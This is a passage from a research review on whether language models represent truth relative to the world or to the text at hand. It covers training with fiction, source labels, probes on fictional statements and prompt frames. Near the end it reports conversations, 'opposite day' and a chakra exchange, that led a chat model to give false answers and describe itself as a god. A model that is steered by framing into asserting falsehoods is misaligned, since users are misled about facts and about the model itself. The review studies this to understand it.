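The closest experimental evidence comes from mathematics. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions either contained random errors or followed one false rule for every problem of a type. Krestnikov then calculated the correct solution's share of the total probability that a model gave to it and to every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution a 50% share.

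In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 59.0% with random errors and 48.8% with the consistent false rule. Krestnikov attributes most of the shortfall from 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. Models of up to 3 billion parameters also stayed between 49% and 51% on consistent errors. The usual test, which compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, gave 87% for random errors. This test overstates the preference for truth because the model divides its probability for wrong answers among many of them.

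Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs with one fixed set of substitutions, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original in 46% to 49% of comparisons. The altered text resembles an alternate history that isn't labeled as fiction. How often a version appeared in training mattered much more than whether it was true. When the consistent but false mathematics made up 60% of the examples, models preferred it in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%.

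Consistent errors did not all do equally well. When a rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution, the correct version got 55.6% of the probability, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. The study is a single-author preprint on small models, and Krestnikov measured their outputs without looking for a truth direction. The problems also contained no clues about which set of rules applied, whereas stories usually do. Still, the results suggest that prediction alone gives world truth little or no advantage over a consistent alternative that is equally common. In an ordinary training set, world truth would have an advantage because most documents agree on it.

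### An illustration: 15% framed, 20% divergent

The size of that advantage depends on how often framed text departs from the world. Nobody has measured this, so these numbers are invented. Suppose that 15% of documents are framed, that 20% of the claims in them are divergent, and that unframed documents are always accurate. If all documents contain equally many claims, the two kinds of truth differ on $0.15\times0.20=3\%$ of claims.

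Now suppose a model has to predict whether a document will affirm or deny a given claim, and that without further information either is equally likely. The table shows how well it could do with different kinds of information:

| What the model can use | Correct best guesses | Average loss per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 1.00 bit |
| World truth | 97% | 0.19 bits |
| World truth, and whether the document is framed | 97% | 0.11 bits |
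| World truth, and which claims the frame changes | 100% | 0 bits |

A single feature for world truth, used as the default everywhere, gets 97% of claims right and removes about four fifths of the loss.

The remaining errors are all in framed documents, where the default is wrong about one claim in five. A model that always assigns 97% probability to world truth has a loss of about 5 bits on each divergent claim and only 0.04 bits on any other, so the 3% of claims that diverge account for 78% of the remaining loss. A model that detects frames can instead assign world truth a probability of 100% outside them and 80% inside them, which cuts the average loss from 0.19 to 0.11 bits per claim.

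Detecting the frame doesn't improve the model's best guesses, though. Four fifths of the claims in a framed document are still true of the world, so world truth is still the best guess. To do better, the model has to know which claims the story changes, either from having memorised the story or from earlier text in the document. The loss is the same whether it stores this knowledge directly or as exceptions to world truth. It might not even need a truth feature of either kind. Once a story has mentioned Baker Street, copying from the earlier text will predict many of the later mentions.

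Models may learn from divergent claims even when those claims are rare. Falsehoods in 0.1% of sequences were enough to produce a truth direction in Ravfogel and colleagues' small model. But that model had almost nothing else to learn. A large model could lower its loss in many other ways, and some of them may lower it more than saving 0.08 bits on an occasional claim would.

The balance also depends on the type of frame. If more than half the claims in some kind of text are divergent, the opposite of world truth predicts them better than world truth does. Few novels are likely to reach that point, but a role-play in which a model talks mainly about its character's own life easily could. This may partly explain why Lampinen and colleagues saw stronger shifts in role-play than after plainly fictional stories.

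### What a story needs from the world

Fiction may strengthen a model's representation of world truth as well as compete with it. In the illustration, 12% of all claims are in framed documents and are also true of the world, four times the number of divergent claims. A model needs to know about the world to predict these claims. For example, it would predict the Holmes stories badly if it didn't know that trains run on timetables, that poison can kill and that mud on a boot shows where someone has walked.

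Stories inherit true claims from the world, which is a good reply to the worry that fiction simply teaches a model falsehoods. But these claims are true in the story too, so predicting them rewards a feature for truth in the frame as much as a feature for truth in the world. Practice on stories helps the model represent what is true in the world only if it uses the same knowledge for stories and factual text, as it might for the location of London.

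The benefit should also vary with the type of knowledge. Novels constantly rely on everyday cause and effect and on how people behave, but they rarely state a chemical formula or a country's population. If the reply is right, training on fiction should improve common sense more than factual recall.

### Training with and without fiction

The obvious test is to train two otherwise identical models, one with fiction and one without, and compare how they represent truth. No one seems to have published this experiment. Some studies have varied the amount of fiction in the training text, but they measured other things.

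Roland and So trained two BERT models on 2 billion words each, one on Wikipedia alone and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels. BERT learns to fill in a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, and they tested both models on this task with passages that were in neither model's training data. On Wikipedia articles, the Wikipedia-only model guessed the hidden word correctly 65% of the time, compared with 63% for the mixed model. On novels, the mixed model was right 66% of the time, compared with 54% for the Wikipedia-only model.

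Training on novels improved predictions for a couple of dozen words, even on Wikipedia. Many were pronouns, such as "you", "she" and "them", and others included "know", "want", "could" and "would". It worsened predictions for some first names, including "michelle" and "ronnie". When Roland and So had the models generate sentences, the one trained only on Wikipedia produced statements about elections, birds' nests and chart positions. About half of the other model's sentences contained dialogue, and another quarter described characters' thoughts or actions. They conclude that BERT learns from fiction how to keep track of characters and how they relate to one another.

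They did not set out to measure truth, and their results are weak evidence about it. Keeping track of who "she" refers to would help a model work out what is true in a story, but it would also help with a biography. The small loss of accuracy on Wikipedia is also hard to interpret, because the novels replaced a quarter of the encyclopedia text, and the reduced training on articles could alone explain the loss.

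Two older studies found that training on books helps, but neither separated fiction from other books. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that removing books from the training text was among the most harmful changes for question answering. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), a model trained on Wikipedia and a book corpus scored 73.24 on a set of language tasks, compared with 71.36 for one trained on filtered web text. The researchers linked the higher score to a reading test that draws heavily on fiction. Answers on such a test are correct if the given passage supports them, so the test rewards truth in the frame rather than world truth.

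A Norwegian project did separate the two. De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, took a model with 7 billion parameters that they had trained mainly on Scandinavian text and continued its training on different collections. Fiction was the only collection that lowered the model's average performance, by 1.40%, while nonfiction books raised it by 3.22%. The scores for individual skills, out of 100, are more informative:

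| Continued training on | Fairness and truthfulness | World knowledge | Common sense | Variation and readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 53.5 | 41.1 | 39.9 | 59.7 |
| Fiction books | 48.0 | 39.7 | 41.4 | 64.3 |
| Nonfiction books | 56.5 | 41.1 | 40.7 | 60.1 |
| Newspapers | 48.0 | 41.6 | 37.8 | 60.9 |

Fiction lowered the model's truthfulness score, but newspapers lowered it by just as much, so the drop is weak evidence that invented stories make a model less truthful. The score also combines a test of common misconceptions with a test of social bias. The changes in common sense and world knowledge fit the prediction that fiction helps more with everyday reasoning than with facts, but they are only about 1.5 points each, and de la Rosa and colleagues trained only one model per collection. Every model received the same number of training steps, and the fiction collection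 was less than half the size of the nonfiction one. Training must therefore have repeated the novels more often than the nonfiction, which could also have affected the results.

### Labelling the source

Developers could also keep the fiction and tell the model where each document comes from. If a model has to use some of its capacity to work out what kind of text it is reading, a label should make this easier. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. They never trained the model to predict the label.

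With these labels, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7 on ten tests after 160 billion tokens, compared with 55.7 for a model without them. The unlabelled model needed 240 billion tokens to catch up. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the labels raised the score from 35.2 to 38.5. The extra training raised the unlabelled model's score to 37.8, so the gain from the labels does not show a special effect on truthfulness.

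Gao and colleagues could also change the model's answers by changing the label. On a test of common sense, the model scored 54.7 with no label, 60.9 when the question followed the address of a trivia website, and 53.6 when it followed that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The model had the same knowledge each time, so how much of it the model used in its answers depended partly on the supposed source. We would expect this if the model learns what is normal for each source. The scores don't show whether the model's internal representation of truth changed along with its answers.

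The wording of the label seems to matter little. Gao and colleagues replaced the addresses with scrambled codes, and the results suggested that labels work mainly by grouping documents from the same source. If so, a model wouldn't need the word "fiction" to learn that the pages of a fan encyclopedia belong together.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with full web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion tokens without them, but that labels for topic and format made no noticeable difference to training speed. A format label such as "creative writing" is probably the closest thing in these experiments to telling a model that a page is fiction. *Beyond URLs* (2025) also found faster learning only with fine-grained labels. But broad labels can still change what a model represents, since probes identified a document's topic more accurately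 in models trained with either fine or broad labels than in a model trained without any.

Labels can also hurt a model's performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial text generated from formal grammars, so the researchers knew the hidden properties behind each document. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring these properties from a short prompt, though they caught up when the prompt was longer. If the same holds for fiction, a model trained with clear labels would get less practice at recognising a story from its content. It might then be worse at recognising a single sentence about Holmes as fiction without a label or surrounding story.

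## How models represent well-known fiction when no story is in the prompt

The sentence "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" is true in the cartoon series *SpongeBob SquarePants* but false in reality, because no such city exists. A model given only this sentence has no surrounding story or instruction to role-play, so it can draw only on what it learned about the names in training.

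If a model represents truth relative to the text at hand, a sentence placing Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean should fall towards the true end of a truth direction, and the same sentence with "Atlantic" towards the false end. If the model represents truth about the real world separately, both versions should score about the same, since neither is true of the real world. If there is no single truth feature, the Pacific version might score high just because "Bikini Bottom" and "Pacific Ocean" are a familiar pairing, while a correct sentence about a town in an obscure novel might score low.

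### Counting fiction as true

*Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tests how much a model's separation of true statements from others depends on which statements are counted as true. The current version of the paper uses 21 open models, up from 16 in the first version. They come from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and have 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the newest is from March 2025.

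The statements place cities in countries, match medicines to diseases or define words, and each comes in a plain and a negated form. Some are true or false statements about real things. Dies and colleagues label two other kinds, fictional and invented, as neither true nor false. The fictional statements use cities from books, films and games; medicines and diseases from online lists and a spoof medical guide; and words from Roald Dahl's stories and from Dothraki and Na'vi, two languages made up for the screen. The invented statements use names like "Staakess", which a program generated to imitate the letter patterns of either real or fictional names. Dies and colleagues removed any generated names that matched something known.

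A probe first learned to separate the true statements from everything else. Dies and colleagues then relabelled one kind of statement as true and trained the probe again. Let $B$ be the set of true statements that the original probe classes as true, and $R$ the members of $B$ that the retrained probe no longer does. The retraction rate is

$$\rho = \frac{|R|}{|B|}.$$

The rate can rise above zero because a linear probe has a single flat boundary, and moving it to include the new statements can leave some of the old ones on the wrong side. As a control, Dies and colleagues relabelled random activations with the same average and spread as the model's own.

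A second version used prompts instead of probes. The models answered multiple-choice questions about whether statements were true, first with no context and then after a list of supposed beliefs that included the relabelled kind of statement. Here $\rho$ is the share of true statements that a model accepted without the list but not with it.

In this table, the prompt figures are medians across models, and the probe figures come from adding up the published counts for all 21 models:

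| Counted as true | Prompts, cities | Prompts, words | Probes, cities | Probes, medicines | Probes, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, spelled like real names | 51% | 49% | 0.8% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Invented, spelled like fictional names | 53% | 67% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| All fictional statements | 27% | 34% | 2.2% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Only those correct in the fiction | 17% | 29% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
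| Random activations | n/a | n/a | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

When prompts listed statements as supposed beliefs, familiar fiction changed the models' answers much less than invented statements did. The gap was widest for statements about cities and words. The order of the conditions stayed mostly the same with shorter lists of 20 or 50 statements, and with a baseline that listed real facts instead of an empty one. But presenting statements as beliefs is itself a mild frame, so these results partly reflect how models respond to instructions.

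The probe results are much less clear. Dies and colleagues describe them as broadly in line with the prompt results, but the order reverses for cities, where fictional statements made the probe stop accepting more than twice as many true statements as invented ones did. Random activations, which have no meaning, had about the same effect as fictional statements for cities and words, and about the same effect as invented statements for medicines. Most of the rates are so low that they mainly show how little the probe had to change.

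Relabelling had a larger effect on the opposite error, in which the original probe missed true statements. Retraining corrected many of these misses. For cities, it corrected 40% when fiction was labelled true and 63% when invented statements with names spelled like real ones were labelled true, compared with 14% for random activations. This is unsurprising, because a probe trained on a broader category of truth is more likely to classify statements as true.

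Dies and colleagues also tried the simple averaging probe that Marks and Tegmark used. When they counted all fictional statements about medicines as true, the probe stopped classifying 4.7% of the true statements as true. When they counted only the statements that are correct in the fiction, that figure was 0.1%. It was also lower for correct fiction in the other two domains (1.6% versus 6.0% for cities, 2.7% versus 11.9% for words). But the correct statements are a subset of the fictional ones, so they would move the average less even if the model did not already represent them as true. The probe also stopped classifying between 40% and 79% of true statements as true when random activations were counted as true, and Dies and colleagues consider it poorly suited to the task.

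### Familiarity or a region for fiction

Dies and colleagues attribute the pattern to familiarity. They argue that models' truth judgments are less stable on unfamiliar material, and that training text includes Bikini Bottom but not Staakess. They measure familiarity as the average probability that a model gives to the tokens of the names in a statement. By this measure, fictional statements are less familiar than real ones and more familiar than invented ones in nearly every case. The real statements that flipped also tended to involve obscure or ambiguous things. Rare concepts were a recurring theme in 15 of the 21 models, and ambiguous names, such as Lima in Ohio, in 10. These themes are only exploratory, because a language model suggested them and the researchers merged them by hand.

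The measure seems to capture familiarity with names more than with claims, since false statements score almost as high as true ones (0.240 versus 0.248 for cities in the chat version of Llama-3.3-70B). It still allows a rough check of whether familiarity protects truth judgments. In that model, fictional cities were about nine times as familiar as invented ones and fictional words about eight times, but fictional medicines were less than twice as familiar. If the explanation is right, fiction should have the largest advantage over invented statements for cities and words. It did when the models were prompted for answers. The explanation fits their activations less well, because probes showed a clear advantage for fiction only for medicines, where the difference in familiarity is smallest.

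Another reading is that known fiction already has its own region in the activations. Dies and colleagues reported in their first version that fictional statements "remain more coherently clustered", and in the current version the activations of these statements lie at least as close together as those of invented statements. If a group is compact and lies apart from everything else, a linear probe can tilt to include it in the true class without moving any real statement across the boundary. There is also separate evidence that models distinguish fictional things from real ones. In work on training inside a frame, one model gave real entities a probability of 0.994 of being real and known fictional ones 0.002.

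These readings overlap, because a model can only recognise fiction that appeared in its training text. Relabelling false statements about real cities as true could separate them, since these statements aren't fiction but the names in them are as familiar as those in true statements. If familiarity matters, counting "Paris is in Japan" as true should do little damage. If fiction is easy to absorb because it lies apart from ordinary statements, relabelling these falsehoods should do much more damage, since they presumably lie among the ordinary statements.

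A separate region would fit the second view, but a low retraction rate is poor evidence about whether the model represents fiction as true. It shows that a probe can accommodate fictional statements once someone labels them as true, but not where those statements stood before the relabelling. They could have been near the true end, the false end or in between, and the probe could still have accommodated them easily.

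Another problem with the word statements is that a correct definition of a Na'vi word is arguably true of the real world, since the word means what its published dictionary says. The city statements are a cleaner test, though many of them combine a fictional place with a real one, as when the animated series *Family Guy* puts the town of Quahog in Rhode Island.

### A third class for the unknown

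The label "neither true nor false" comes from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, whose material Dies and colleagues reused and extended. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define truth relative to what a model has learned. Write $K$ for that knowledge and $\phi$ for a statement, and let $\zeta$ and $\xi$ be thresholds between 0 and 1. Then

$$\phi \text{ is } \begin{cases}\text{true} & \text{if } P(\phi \mid K) \ge \zeta,\\ \text{false} & \text{if } P(\lnot\phi \mid K) \ge \xi,\\ \text{neither} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

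Most probes allow only the first two outcomes and usually read only the last token. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe that reads every token of a statement. They split "The city of Riga is in Latvia" into "The city of Riga is in" and "Latvia", the word that completes the claim. One classifier picks the most informative tokens, and a second learns from those that belong to the completing part. They trained one of these two-stage detectors for each of the three classes and combined the outputs. A further step gives each statement a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, and a set with two labels means the probe's result is uncertain.

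Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this probe on 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Ordinary two-class probes often confidently classified invented statements as true or false, even when given the same way of indicating uncertainty. The three-class probe classified statements better and generalized better to other subjects. Its directions for "true" and "false" were also far from opposite, scoring 1.93 on a scale where 1 means they lie along a single line and 2 means they are fully independent. This is a problem for any method that assumes falsehood is simply the reverse of truth.

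The directions also seem to affect the models' behaviour. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted the activations along each direction just before the completing word, then compared the effect on the correct word with that on a random word of the same length. The standardised difference was 0.44 for their "true" direction and 0.16 for the averaging probe's direction. A two-class method that also tracks whether a sentence contains a negation reached 0.41, so three classes may not be needed to find a direction that affects the model's behaviour.

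The third class stands for what a model has never learned about, rather than for fiction, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad made sure that the names in it appear in no known fiction. The claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific is different, because the training text gives it plenty of support. By the definition above, it would count as true unless the model has also learned that the place is fictional and discounts the claim for that reason. Dies and colleagues put fiction in the "neither" class because it has no real-world truth value, so that label covers both claims a model has never learned about and claims it may have learned very well.

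### Events that could not happen

Some fiction can be recognized by the events in it. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that separate four kinds of event. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable and with fire impossible. Chilling it with "yesterday" is inconceivable, because the sentence makes no sense in any world.

They built each direction from pairs of nearly identical sentences in different categories, by averaging the difference between the activations at the two full stops. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence lay further along the direction. The sentences used to build the directions described physically impossible events, such as baking a cake inside a freezer, and nonsensical ones, such as baking a cake inside a sigh. The test sentences broke other rules. In one, someone is about to be born with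 two wings, and in another, a laptop buys a teacher.

In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions made every distinction tested at least as well as sentence probability did, even when the two sentences in a pair contained the same words in a different order. Smaller models did worse. During training, the models first separated nonsense from everything else, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible.

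The directions also predicted human judgments. Lepori and colleagues fitted a simple model to people's answers about which events are possible, using either the directions in Gemma-2-9B or that model's sentence probabilities:

| Someone is about to ... | People who said "possible" | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
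| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

This is evidence against a strong version of the third view, under which probes would mostly pick up likely wording. Models encode something about how the world works beyond how likely a sentence is. A model could use this information to identify a city of talking sea creatures as something from a cartoon.

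A claim can be possible without being true. Nothing about Sherlock Holmes's address is impossible, and the same goes for a false claim like "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". The sentences in these experiments describe unnamed people doing things, so they don't show whether models represent "Peter Pan can fly" as impossible or as a familiar fact about Peter Pan. A study of known fiction should include both realistic and fantastical stories, because a low score for a fantastical claim might only reflect that the event is impossible.

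### Recognising fiction and scoring it

A model may recognise that Bikini Bottom is fictional and still represent its location in the same way as that of a real city. Suppose, as an illustration, that the activation for a statement is

$$x = c\,t + m\,f + r.$$

Here $c$ is $+1$ if the claim is correct in the kind of text it belongs to and $-1$ if it is incorrect. The marker $m$ is 1 for fictional things and 0 for real ones. The vectors $t$ and $f$ are the directions in which the model stores these two facts, and $r$ is everything else. A truth probe with direction $\theta$ gives the score

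$$\theta\cdot x = c\,(\theta\cdot t) + m\,(\theta\cdot f) + \theta\cdot r.$$

If the probe's training data contains only real things, then $m=0$ in every example, so the data does not constrain $\theta\cdot f$. If that product is near zero, the correct sentence about Bikini Bottom will score as high as "Paris is in France". If it is strongly negative, the probe will score both correct and incorrect claims about Bikini Bottom as false. The model recognises the fiction equally well in both cases, and a second probe could read the fiction marker perfectly from the same activations.

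Older models sometimes failed to use such knowledge in their answers. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) describes a method that shifts a model's activations while it answers, to make it more truthful. In one example, the unaltered model answered that Harry Potter lives at 4 Privet Drive "in real life". With the shift, it named J.K. Rowling as the only real person to have lived there, which replaces the character with a real person but is also wrong. Even with the shift, it placed Holmes and Watson on Baker Street in real life and answered that everyone named Storm can control the weather. These are a few answers from an old model, but they suggest that a shift towards truthfulness doesn't reliably stop a model from treating fiction as fact.

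### The missing comparison

What is needed is a set of bare sentences in which truth in the story and truth in the world vary independently, such as these claims about whether a place exists:

| Statement | In the series | Of the world | Familiar pairing of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| A city called Bikini Bottom lies on the floor of the Pacific | true | false | yes |
| No city called Bikini Bottom lies on the floor of the Pacific | false | true | yes |
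| A city called Bikini Bottom lies on the floor of the Atlantic | false | false | no |
| No city called Bikini Bottom lies on the floor of the Atlantic | true | true | no |

Each column has a different pattern, so the scores along a truth direction would show which property it follows. Negation could still confound the result, because the sentences that are true of the world are exactly those that begin with "No", and earlier probes have scored sentences as false or true based on negation. The probe should therefore be trained on matching sentences about real cities, where "No city called Lima lies in Peru" is false and "No city called Lima lies in Brazil" is true. A full study would need many stories, some famous and some obscure.

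No one seems to have published this comparison. *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation* (2024) asked models both "Is this true?" and "Is this true in the real world?" about the same statements, but treated these as two wordings of one question that should get the same answer. For well-known fiction, different answers to the two would be informative.

Researchers have run half of the comparison on activations, training probes on correct claims about fiction, such as "Peter Pan can fly", and altered versions, such as "Captain America's real name is Tony Stark". These probes separated true from false claims about the real world almost perfectly, and probes trained on real-world claims did the same for fiction. A direction learned from real facts therefore scores correct fictional claims higher than incorrect ones. This is hard to reconcile with a direction that tracks only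 real-world truth, which should score both kinds of fictional claim alike.

The result fits the first view, but other explanations remain. Correct claims about famous characters are more common in text than altered ones, and the researchers presented every claim as the reply to a request for a fact, which may have led the model to treat it as one. Their measure only ranks fictional claims against each other, so it would give the same result whether correct fictional claims scored as high as real truths or all scored below real falsehoods. The study also found some separation between kinds of truth. After the researchers erased the directions that predicted one kind, new probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own material.

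The angle between a probe for truth in the story and a probe for truth in the world can be a misleading measure of how much they differ. In the experiment with fictional claims, most pairs of probes were close to right angles, including pairs where one probe worked almost perfectly on the other's material. The activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied mainly along fewer than 200, so differences in the remaining dimensions dominated the angle. Weighting each dimension by how much the activations vary along it gave a much better guide to whether two probes agree. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the direction for a historical figure's beliefs was nearly at right angles to the truth direction, but this result is therefore weaker support for the second view than it first appears.

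Part of the missing comparison could be made with existing data. Dies and colleagues recorded which of their fictional statements are correct in the source, and they released their data and code. One could train a probe only on the real-world statements, then use it to score correct and incorrect statements about fictional cities alongside true and false real-world statements.

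## Whether a frame in the prompt changes what is represented as true

A model can draw on a frame in its prompt, such as a supposition, a story or a character to play, as well as on what it learned in training. If models represent truth relative to their current role, a claim whose truth differs between the frame and the world should switch sides along the truth direction once the frame is in the prompt. If they represent truth about the world separately, the frame should change their answers but mostly not the claim's position along that direction.

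### Premises and what follows from them

Hypotheticals are the simplest test, because one sentence can set up the frame and the next can follow from it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) measures how a probe's output for a sentence depends on the sentence before it. Some of the material describes a picture that the model can't see. A typical prompt gives the premise that "Four children are playing in some water" is a correct description, then the hypothesis that "The children are wet" is also correct. The model can't tell what is in the picture from its knowledge of the world, so the premise works much like a supposition. The rest of the material uses school science questions, where the premises are facts, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and the hypothesis is an answer to the question.

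This table gives average outputs for the averaging probe in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, where 1 means true and 0 means false. Schouten and colleagues trained the probe either on hypotheses alone or on hypotheses that followed their premises. Each hypothesis appeared with its premise, with the premise called incorrect, with an unrelated premise, with a string of random characters, and with no premise. The "no premise" column averages over both supported and contradicted hypotheses.

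| Material and probe training | Supporting premise | Supporting premise, called incorrect | No premise | Contradicting premise, called incorrect | Contradicting premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, without premises | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Science, with premises | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Pictures, without premises | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Pictures, with premises | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

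On the science questions, a supporting premise raised the score, a contradicting one lowered it, and calling the premise incorrect removed most of the effect. Even the probe trained without premises responded to them.

Calling the premise incorrect made little difference on the picture descriptions. If "Four children are playing in some water" is wrong, there is little reason to think the children are wet, but the probe's score fell only from 0.86 to 0.79. This may be partly due to a known flaw in the dataset, which is that one can often guess whether a hypothesis is right without seeing the premise. One label-free probe ignored the premises and still classified 63% of the picture hypotheses correctly.

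Irrelevant text also moved the scores. For the averaging probe trained without premises, random characters changed the output for a science hypothesis about 70% as much as the real premise did, and an unrelated premise changed it about 80% as much. For hypotheses about pictures, both changed it about as much as the real premise. Training the probe with premises reduced these effects, but they were still at least half as large as the real premise's effect. A shift along a truth direction after a story is therefore weak evidence that the model has responded to the story's claims, unless irrelevant text of the same length causes a smaller shift.

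Schouten and colleagues found no layer in which a probe was both accurate and unaffected by the premises. This counts against the simplest form of the second view, in which some part of the model represents what is true in the world regardless of context. Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, seemed to increase the influence of context. In the later layers of OLMo, an open model, the tuned version distinguished more sharply between affirmed and denied premises. Schouten and colleagues take this to mean that tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation.

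They also tested whether the direction plays a part in the inference. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, they shifted the activations of affirmed premises towards the false end without changing the text. Scores dropped for hypotheses that followed from those premises and rose for hypotheses that contradicted them, by at most about ten percentage points. A premise's position along the direction therefore affects what the model represents about its consequences, but it probably accounts for only part of the premise's effect on them.

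### Context that contradicts stored knowledge

The science premises were all facts, so they couldn't show what happens when the text and the world disagree. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, included passages written to contradict what a model had learned. They used four chat models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and gave each model four prompts per statement, asking it to support or refute the statement with or without a passage of context. They then subtracted the activation for the false completion from the activation for the true one. Writing $v_c$ for this difference with context and $v_{nc}$ for the difference without it, the angle between them is

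$$\theta = \arccos\frac{v_c\cdot v_{nc}}{\lVert v_c\rVert\,\lVert v_{nc}\rVert}.$$

The two vectors were nearly at right angles in early layers. They moved closer together in the middle layers, where probes for truth also tend to work best, and then either stayed about as close or moved apart again. Passages that contradicted the model's knowledge produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it, and in three of the four models these angles grew again in the later layers. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, contradicting passages turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees more than irrelevant text did, depending on the kind of irrelevant text. Agreeing passages turned it anywhere from 10 degrees less to 2 degrees more than irrelevant text did.

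Context also tended to push the true and false completions further apart. Adarsh and colleagues measure this by relative magnitude, which is above 1 if the separation grows. In Llama's final layer it was 1.34 for agreeing passages and 1.20 for contradicting ones, but in two of the other models it was close to 1 for both kinds of passage. The values were unremarkable, from 0.96 to 1.13, for a dataset of claims about films with a synopsis as the context.

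These measures are weaker evidence about truth than they seem. Swapping the true and false labels on a statement would change its vectors from $v_c$ and $v_{nc}$ to $-v_c$ and $-v_{nc}$, which have the same lengths and the same angle between them. The results would therefore be identical even if every label were wrong. The measures describe how context changes the contrast between supporting a claim and refuting it, and some of that contrast presumably comes from the instruction to do one or the other.

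*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested probes on questions where a reply counts as correct if it follows the supplied text, even if that text is false. Adarsh and colleagues report that probes trained on plain facts also worked on these questions. The direction a probe finds could transfer this way if it tracked support from any source, whether the supplied text or the training text.

### Conversations that reverse the direction

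Lampinen and colleagues studied longer and more natural contexts, mainly using Gemma 3 27B, an open chat model from Google. They wrote yes/no questions, half of which had "Yes" as the factual answer. Some were general, such as whether sound can travel through space, and others concerned the topic of a particular conversation. They appended each question to the conversation twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the model's activations at the answer word. This let them score both the answer Gemma would have given and the one it would not.

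They trained a linear probe on 90% of the general questions to predict whether an answer was factual. Let $\phi(q,a)$ be the probe's raw score for answer $a$ to question $q$, with $a^{+}$ the factual answer and $a^{-}$ the other one. The margin over a set of questions is

$$\text{margin}=\sum_i\left[\phi(q_i,a_i^{+})-\phi(q_i,a_i^{-})\right].$$

The margin is positive when the factual answers score higher overall and negative when the non-factual answers do. It doesn't change if a conversation lowers the scores of both equally.

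Lampinen and colleagues began with a short exchange in which the user declares "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. In the scripted replies, the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and the Earth is larger than the sun. After this exchange, their probe scored wrong answers to new science questions as more factual than the right ones. They suspected that the probe had found the answer the model treats as correct behaviour, which in ordinary chat is also the factual answer because developers train chat models to answer factually. They therefore added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the probe's training data, still labelled by the facts, and used this stricter probe for their main experiments.

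The first main conversation was a published one in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the second, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras, the body's energy centres in some Indian traditions, and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma had written neither, but the prompt presented the replies as its own. In both cases the margin stayed positive for general facts and turned negative for questions about the conversation's topic. Gemma's answers changed in the same way:

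| Questions answered correctly | No conversation | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | n/a |
| Chakras | 77.8% | n/a | n/a | 0% |

After the chakra conversation, Gemma got every chakra question wrong but still answered 95.0% of general questions correctly, so the long conversation had not simply disabled the probe or confused the model. Human readers treat frames in a similar way, since they still assume that sound can't cross a vacuum when a character preaches about chakras.

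The direction and the answers changed together, as the first view predicts. The reversal also appeared when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. It held from about a third of the way through the model's layers, where the probe first becomes reliable, to the last layer. Directions found by CCS often reversed too.

Lampinen and colleagues then scripted an argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. The margin swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was. In another test, they added one exchange to the end of the chakra conversation, in which the user calls the conversation an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. This moved the margin much of the way back, though not above zero. They attribute the changes to role-play partly because of these quick reversals.

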